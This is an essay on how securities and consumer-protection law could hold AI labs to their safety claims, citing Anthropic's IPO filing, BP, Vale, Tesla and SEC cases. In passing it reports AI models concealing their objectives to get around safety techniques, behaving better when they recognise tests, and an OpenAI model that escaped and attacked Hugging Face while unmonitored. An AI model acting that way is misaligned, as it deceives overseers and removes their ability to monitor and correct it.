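In 1995 Congress gave companies a "safe harbor" from private suits over forward-looking statements. The safe harbor covers forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, and also forecasts by people who do not know they are false, according to the law firm Proskauer. Tesla used it to defeat a suit over its goal of making 5,000 cars a week, although factory staff had suggested to Musk that the goal was unreasonable (Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021)).

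The safe harbor does not cover an initial public offering. Congress reserved it for companies that already file public reports, since investors can compare their forecasts with a track record. A company selling shares to the public for the first time has no such record and a strong motive to make its future sound good. A prediction in Anthropic's prospectus is therefore not protected by the safe harbor, though the same prediction could be in the company's first annual report.

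The difference is smaller than it sounds, because judges had already developed a similar doctrine under which specific warnings can protect a forecast from liability. Opinions in a prospectus also have some protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about the basis for it that conflict with what a reasonable investor would understand from the statement.

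### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes their warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor could hardly prove this warning false, and would struggle to argue that Anthropic had hidden the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) still thinks the company is downplaying both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. That may be right, but a court is unlikely to hold a company liable for the tone of its warnings.

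Statements about the present are easier to test. Anthropic says that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It also says the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. Anthropic's records would show whether these statements are true. If internal tests had found that the models could get around nearly all of the company's safety techniques, "some" would be misleading.

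Anthropic says on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to help ensure that managers "responsibly" balance the company's goals. That word is too vague to enforce, but the voting rights are definite. The trust can generally elect a majority of the board, while the founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An investor who had counted on the trust to keep Anthropic safe could not easily complain about a weakness visible in the prospectus.

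The passage on faster AI research would give a court more to assess. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI development, to roughly twice the earlier pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred.

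That correction matters because a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule to Google's parent company in *In re Alphabet* (2021), over a privacy flaw that Google had found but not disclosed. If Anthropic had kept its original wording, investors would have had a fairly good argument that it was misleading, but they would also have had to show it was material. Section 11 applies to the text in force when the company sells the shares, so a company can fix this kind of mistake while the filing is still a draft. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) two days before trading began.

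The 2 November version also said Anthropic might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November the company said it had determined that the threshold had been met, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Although it is a fact that Anthropic made this determination, the determination itself is largely an opinion. Investors could challenge that opinion if Anthropic had no serious forecasts behind it or had ignored forecasts that contradicted it. The outside evaluator METR said Anthropic's redactions had kept METR from communicating some of those forecasts, so investors would probably need a lawsuit to see them.

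In its August risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. The published statement was accurate, but an investor could reasonably have pictured a company much further from the threshold. Because the statement was in a risk report, an investor suing over it would have to use Rule 10b-5 and prove intent or recklessness. That would be difficult because most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

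A defined threshold may also be easier to sue over than a general claim. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) describes a suit over General Motors' Cruise robotaxis. A judge dismissed the claims about "fully driverless" cars but let the claims about "Level 4 autonomy" go forward, although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. The judge could not yet tell whether the cars met the technical standard. Anthropic, however, wrote its own standard and has a lot of room to judge what the earlier pace was.

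### Safety statements at BP and Vale

BP promised to improve safety after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused a vast oil spill. Investors alleged that BP had exaggerated its progress on process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks. They said, for example, that BP had not disclosed that its new safety system excluded contractor-owned rigs such as Deepwater Horizon.

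A federal judge in Texas let some of these claims proceed but would not let people who had bought shares before the explosion sue as a class, and an appeals court agreed in *Ludlow v. BP* (2015). These investors wanted compensation for the entire fall in the share price after the accident, arguing that they would not have bought shares if they had known the true risk. The court replied that some of them would have bought anyway. A court could say the same of Anthropic's investors, since they bought shares in a company that had warned them of catastrophe. Section 11 would help them by making the company prove which part of the loss had another cause.

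Investors who bought BP shares after the explosion sued over the company's low public estimates of how much oil was leaking, and BP settled for $175 million in 2016. It had already agreed in 2012 to pay the SEC $525 million over the same estimates. Investors did not recover money as a class for the safety claims BP made before the spill.

The SEC's case against the Brazilian mining company Vale concerned safety claims made before a disaster. In January 2019 Vale's dam at Brumadinho collapsed and killed 270 people. Vale had told investors that all its dams were certified as stable. The SEC alleged that Vale had obtained stability certificates by deceiving auditors, and had known for years that the Brumadinho dam fell short of international standards. In 2023 Vale settled for $55.9 million without admitting or denying the allegations.

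Vale's claim about certificates was definite, and the SEC had evidence of what the company knew about the dam. A lab would risk a similar case if it told investors that every model had passed an outside safety review when its staff knew that the reviewers had seen doctored results.

### Why Tesla's investors lost

In *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, investors alleged that Tesla and Musk had misled them about self-driving technology between 2019 and 2023. The trial judge dismissed the complaint in 2024 but let the investors amend it. According to Insurance Journal (2024), she was not persuaded by Musk's nearly $34 billion profit from selling shares during that period. The amended complaint also failed, and the investors appealed.

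The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025) on two grounds. First, the investors had not adequately alleged that the statements were false. The court understood Musk to mean that drivers were safer with the technology than without it, a weaker claim than that the car drove more safely than a person. It treated at least four of his eight timing predictions as opinions, and the investors had not shown that he disbelieved them. Second, the investors had not adequately alleged intent or extreme recklessness. Tesla had repeatedly warned that the technology was complex and might take longer than planned.

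Tesla's warnings thus helped it against investors, although its disclaimers had not stopped California's vehicle regulator from acting against the Autopilot name. Under Section 11, the investors would not have had to prove intent, but they would still have had to show that a statement was false or misleading.

The appeal judges refused to rehear the case, as Mealey's *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reported in January. Their decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. Tesla has still cited it against a newer investor suit, which the company says makes "nearly identical allegations" (Ruscoe (2026), in *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*).

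### The SEC's AI cases

The SEC has had more success with companies whose AI barely worked or did not exist.

| Company | Claim | What the SEC said was true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments | It had never built that capability | $225,000 penalty (2024) |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty (2024) |
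| Presto, a restaurant technology company | Its voice AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | People had to help with the vast majority of orders | Order to stop, with no penalty (2025) |
| Nate, a shopping app | Its AI completed online purchases | Contractors did the work by hand | SEC suit and criminal charges against its founder (2025) |

None of these cases was about safety, but the SEC could apply the same reasoning to a safeguard. If a lab told investors that an automated system watched every training run, and the system covered only a few, the lab would be in much the same position as Presto. Unlike private investors, the SEC does not have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. For some violations, including those in Vale's settlement, it only has to show carelessness.

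### When investors' interests differ from the public's

Securities suits protect people who paid too much for shares. The deaths at Brumadinho affected Vale's investors financially only to the extent that they lowered the share price. Vale's $55.9 million settlement with the SEC was less than 1 percent of the roughly $7 billion it agreed in 2021 to pay for the damage in the state of Minas Gerais.

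Investors have a strong interest in safety when the company must pay for accidents. BP's shares lost about half their value in the two months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, largely because investors expected the company to pay for the spill. A lab's share price might hardly move if its model harmed people who could not sue it. Investor suits therefore depend on other laws, such as product liability and nuisance, to make harm to the public expensive for the company.

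The interests of investors and the public conflict when taking a risk is profitable. If a lab promised to hold back a model until its safeguards were ready, then released it early and won customers, its share price would probably rise. Shareholders would have no loss to sue over unless something went wrong. If the lab kept its promise and lost revenue, shareholders might sue it for not warning them how much the delay would cost.

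Anthropic's research threshold has a similar double meaning. The announcement that AI is speeding up AI development is a safety warning to the public, but it is also good news for investors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI and expects to fall behind its rivals if it fails. Investors would sue if Anthropic had exaggerated the acceleration. The public has more to fear if Anthropic understated it, and in that case shareholders may well have made money.

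A company can also satisfy securities law by disclosing a danger and doing nothing about it. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

Investors who care about safety could also sue under corporate law. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, members of the public cannot sue to enforce that duty, but shareholders in a listed company can if together they own at least 2 percent of its shares or $2 million worth (about 24,100 Anthropic shares at the offering price), whichever is less. They would rarely win a suit over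 how much risk Anthropic takes, because directors generally meet their duty if they make an informed decision, have no personal interest in it and do not act irrationally.

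## Does liability for claims make labs more careful or more silent?

A lab that could be penalized for a false safety claim can protect itself by making the claim true or by not making it. Suppose a lab is deciding whether to advertise that it monitors every training run. The claim is worth B to the lab in sales and goodwill, the monitoring costs C, and a false claim brings a penalty F with probability p. The lab gains B − C if it makes the claim and does the monitoring, B − pF on average if it makes the claim without monitoring, and nothing if it does neither.

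If the expected penalty for a false claim (pF) is larger than the cost of monitoring (C), lying pays worse than monitoring. But the lab will monitor only if the claim's value to it (B) is also larger than C. Otherwise silence pays best, and a larger penalty does not change that. In this simple model, liability makes labs more careful where customers value the claim highly and silent elsewhere, unless another law rules out silence, as SB 53 partly does by making large developers publish a framework. The model leaves out labs that would monitor anyway for their own protection, and honest mistakes, which give even a careful lab a reason to say less.

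### Have AI companies disclosed less?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on what they publish about their main models, including training data, risks and effects on society. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives an average score of about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Stanford HAI, a university institute, reported that xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

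Much of that fall may come from how the researchers gathered the information. In 2024 the companies prepared their own reports, which on average contained previously unpublished information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. If each of those indicators earned a point, the average without them would have been about 41, the same as in 2025. In 2025 seven of the 13 companies submitted reports, and the index's team prepared the other six, including Anthropic's, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The team also changed the indicators and added companies.

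The index offers little evidence about liability in any case, because the 2025 scores predate SB 53 and most of the suits against OpenAI. One pattern that does fit the model above is that companies selling mainly to businesses scored consistently higher, perhaps because business customers ask for documentation before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and the index's researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but have little to gain from a high one.

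Labs have also published model cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August. No US law required any of these documents at the time, so these cases show how weak voluntary promises were, but they are not evidence that labs feared being sued over a card's contents.

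*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17 percent. A company that kept a promise and said nothing about it would score the same as one that broke it. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about their security, so the 17 percent probably understates how well they protect their weights.

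### What happened to disclosure in other industries?

Research on shareholder suits offers better support for the prediction of silence. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) studied companies involved in 827 class actions over their disclosures and found that they gave investors less information afterwards. Companies are not sued at random, and a company in trouble may disclose less for other reasons. Still, the result is the opposite of what one would expect if suits mainly led companies to explain themselves better.

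Environmental researchers call a similar habit "greenhushing". In a 2022 survey of about 1,200 companies, the climate consultancy South Pole found that roughly a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicize them. A survey like this can't establish why companies keep quiet. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) offers an explanation, using an economic model in which activists punish companies for disclosing only their good results. Under some conditions, a company that is unsure of its full record responds by disclosing nothing.

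In June 2024, Canada began requiring companies to have adequate evidence for environmental claims, with penalties of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. The Pathways Alliance, a group of six large oil sands producers, immediately cleared its website and social media and blamed the new law. But the public may not have lost much, since some of the deleted claims may have been unsupported claims that such a law is supposed to remove.

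Anthropic's prospectus is the best example on the other side, because the company revised it to admit that it had already missed an acceleration in AI research. *Anthropic* (2026), a news digest by Ghosts in the Machine, reports that the company also warned it might rewrite its safety policy. Securities law punishes misleading omissions as well as false statements, so staying silent was also risky. Events inside the company may also explain the timing, and the disclosures were heavily hedged.

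### How the labs rewrote their promises

Anthropic and OpenAI have revised their safety frameworks in both directions, but the promises to hold back a model have mostly become weaker.

| Change | Reason the lab gave |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: replaced a fixed sixfold safety margin in its tests with informal estimates | The science of testing could not support a precise margin |
| Anthropic, March 2025: dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching it | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
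| OpenAI, April 2025: dropped its bar on releasing models above "medium" risk and let itself adjust safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without them | A sharper focus on the most important risks |
| Anthropic, May 2025: excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves its security had to stop | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger |
| Anthropic, February 2026: removed its general commitment to pause and made some delays depend on rivals | One lab's pause could leave less careful labs in front |
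| Anthropic, July 2026: ruled that AI research has not crossed its threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold should capture runaway acceleration |

Firstpost reported that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation when it removed its general commitment to pause. In its own, longer explanation, Anthropic said that its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that US politics had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered the removal a broken commitment.

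The replacement is hard to enforce. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to match them. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. To prove a breach, a plaintiff would have to show what Anthropic knew about its rivals' secret projects and what it believed about its own lead.

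OpenAI put more conditions on its own exception. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Outsiders can check whether it meets the duty to announce the change.

Neither lab cited legal liability as a reason for loosening its promises, but a company would be unlikely to disclose that its lawyers had asked for the change. The law's influence is easier to see in how the labs divide up their documents. OpenAI and Anthropic each put their response to SB 53 in a separate framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense rather than any statutory one, and it leaves legal requirements to other documents. This separation lets a lab keep publishing ambitious goals while limiting what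 a regulator can enforce.

The loosened policies have not stopped the labs from doing costly safety work. Anthropic says the old policy led it to build filters against chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Under the new policy, it set a non-binding goal of finding more ways around its own filters than the outside hackers it pays to look for them. It met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had gone public eleven days earlier and faced several lawsuits, so it is hard to say how much of this was conviction and how much was legal caution.

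In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its practice faster than it rewrote its framework. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further and said labs should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier run of this kind. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", a phrase that would make the idea difficult to enforce as a promise.

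### Why safety claims are hard to prove or disprove

Uncertain evidence hurts whichever side has to prove its case. Under the FTC's substantiation rule, a lab with only weak tests has no basis for a definite claim. In a fraud suit, the same weak tests help the lab, because the plaintiff has to prove the claim was false.

Models may behave better when they recognize a test. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may do this more often than the company believes. A lab could therefore report a test result accurately and still give a misleading picture of how the model behaves in use. To show this, a plaintiff would need records of real use, which the lab holds.

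Results also depend on how hard the tester tries. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Persistence matters for safeguards too. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. If an attacker tried ten times, and each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from refusals and a filter that blocks one wording may block the next. Still, a model that refuses 91.5 percent of these requests could fail against most persistent attackers.

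Models also change faster than researchers or courts can study them. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of whether its models help people with dangerous biology, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. A lawsuit takes longer than most such laboratory trials. A lab can also publish statements that seem to conflict within the same week. On 9 November 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that the model had probably not met the threshold for accelerating AI research, and the next day the prospectus said that the company had met it. Zinner points out that both can be true, because one document is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading.

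Some facts are known only inside the lab. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped and attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). No outside test of OpenAI's released products could have uncovered that.

### Audits, whistleblowers and records

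An auditor can see more evidence than a plaintiff but may not be able to publish it. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data in 2026. It could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up its competitors. That is a legitimate worry, but readers have to trust METR's judgment because they cannot check the redacted evidence.

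Even so, the audit produced a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A shareholder or regulator could cite that judgment to demand the redacted figures, which a court can read in private.

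Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed the AI research threshold. In November the company based its conclusion on future models and its overall progress, so it is unclear whether the review requirement has taken effect. Anthropic must also get a review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, but that review can be private. The policy also calls for a third party to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

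*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation to require audits and embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with some embedded evaluators. Such evaluators could notice that a monitoring system was off, which an auditor reading a finished report might miss. But the lab can end the arrangement as long as it is voluntary. Evaluators also help to enforce a claim only if they are allowed to report a false one to a regulator.

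Whistleblowers can help only if they have seen the evidence. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and updates its board on these reports every quarter. Until July 2026 it also promised to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. The change may improve security, but it leaves fewer people who could notice a false statement in the public version.

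Good records can help either a careful lab or a plaintiff prove whether the lab's claims were true. A lab that fears lawsuits may prefer to write less down. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, which would make the company easier to investigate and sue. A legal duty to keep such logs, like the one in the FTC's order against Workado, would remove the advantage of not having them.

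### How large would a penalty have to be?

For a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue, the table multiplies the maximum penalty under each of three laws by the chance that the lab has to pay it. Nobody knows that chance, so the table uses a low figure and a fairly high one.

| Law and number of violations | Maximum penalty | Expected cost at 1% | Expected cost at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $10,000 | $100,000 |
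| SB 53, 100 violations | $100 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| UCL, 12 posts | $30,000 | $300 | $3,000 |
| UCL, 240,000 communications | $600 million | $6 million | $60 million |
| UCL, one million readers | $2.5 billion | $25 million | $250 million |
| AI Act, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | $15 million | $150 million |

The lab earns $1 million about every ten and a half minutes, so a single SB 53 violation hardly matters to it financially. One UCL row has 240,000 communications, roughly the number of violations in the Johnson & Johnson case, where the court set the penalty at half the maximum.

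Suppose the lab promised to finish its safety tests before releasing a model, and finishing them would take two more weeks. If the new model would raise revenue by 5 percent, the delay costs about $96 million in sales. The AI Act's maximum fine would outweigh that loss if the chance of paying it were above 6.4 percent. UCL penalties for 240,000 violations would outweigh it if the chance were above 16 percent. The penalty for one SB 53 violation would be smaller than the lost sales even if the lab were certain to pay it.

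Monitoring can cost more than a short delay. At OpenAI's estimated overhead of 20 percent, a lab that spent $2 billion a year on the computing it monitored would pay $400 million a year for the monitoring. A false claim of full monitoring would be unprofitable only if the chance of the maximum AI Act fine were above 27 percent. Even then, the lab could drop the claim instead of paying for monitoring, unless the law required monitoring.

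These figures leave out consequences that may worry a lab more, such as damages, lost customers and a court order changing how it trains its models. They also assume a fixed chance of enforcement, although a lab partly controls it. OpenAI disclosed the gaps in its own monitoring, and California may use that disclosure against it. If candour mainly helps plaintiffs win, labs will learn to disclose less. Judges can reduce this problem when they set penalties, because the UCL directs them to consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was. They could set a much lower penalty for a failure the lab reported promptly than for one it hid. The UCL also directs them to consider the defendant's wealth, so they could set a higher penalty for a lab with $50 billion in revenue than for a small company that made the same false claim.
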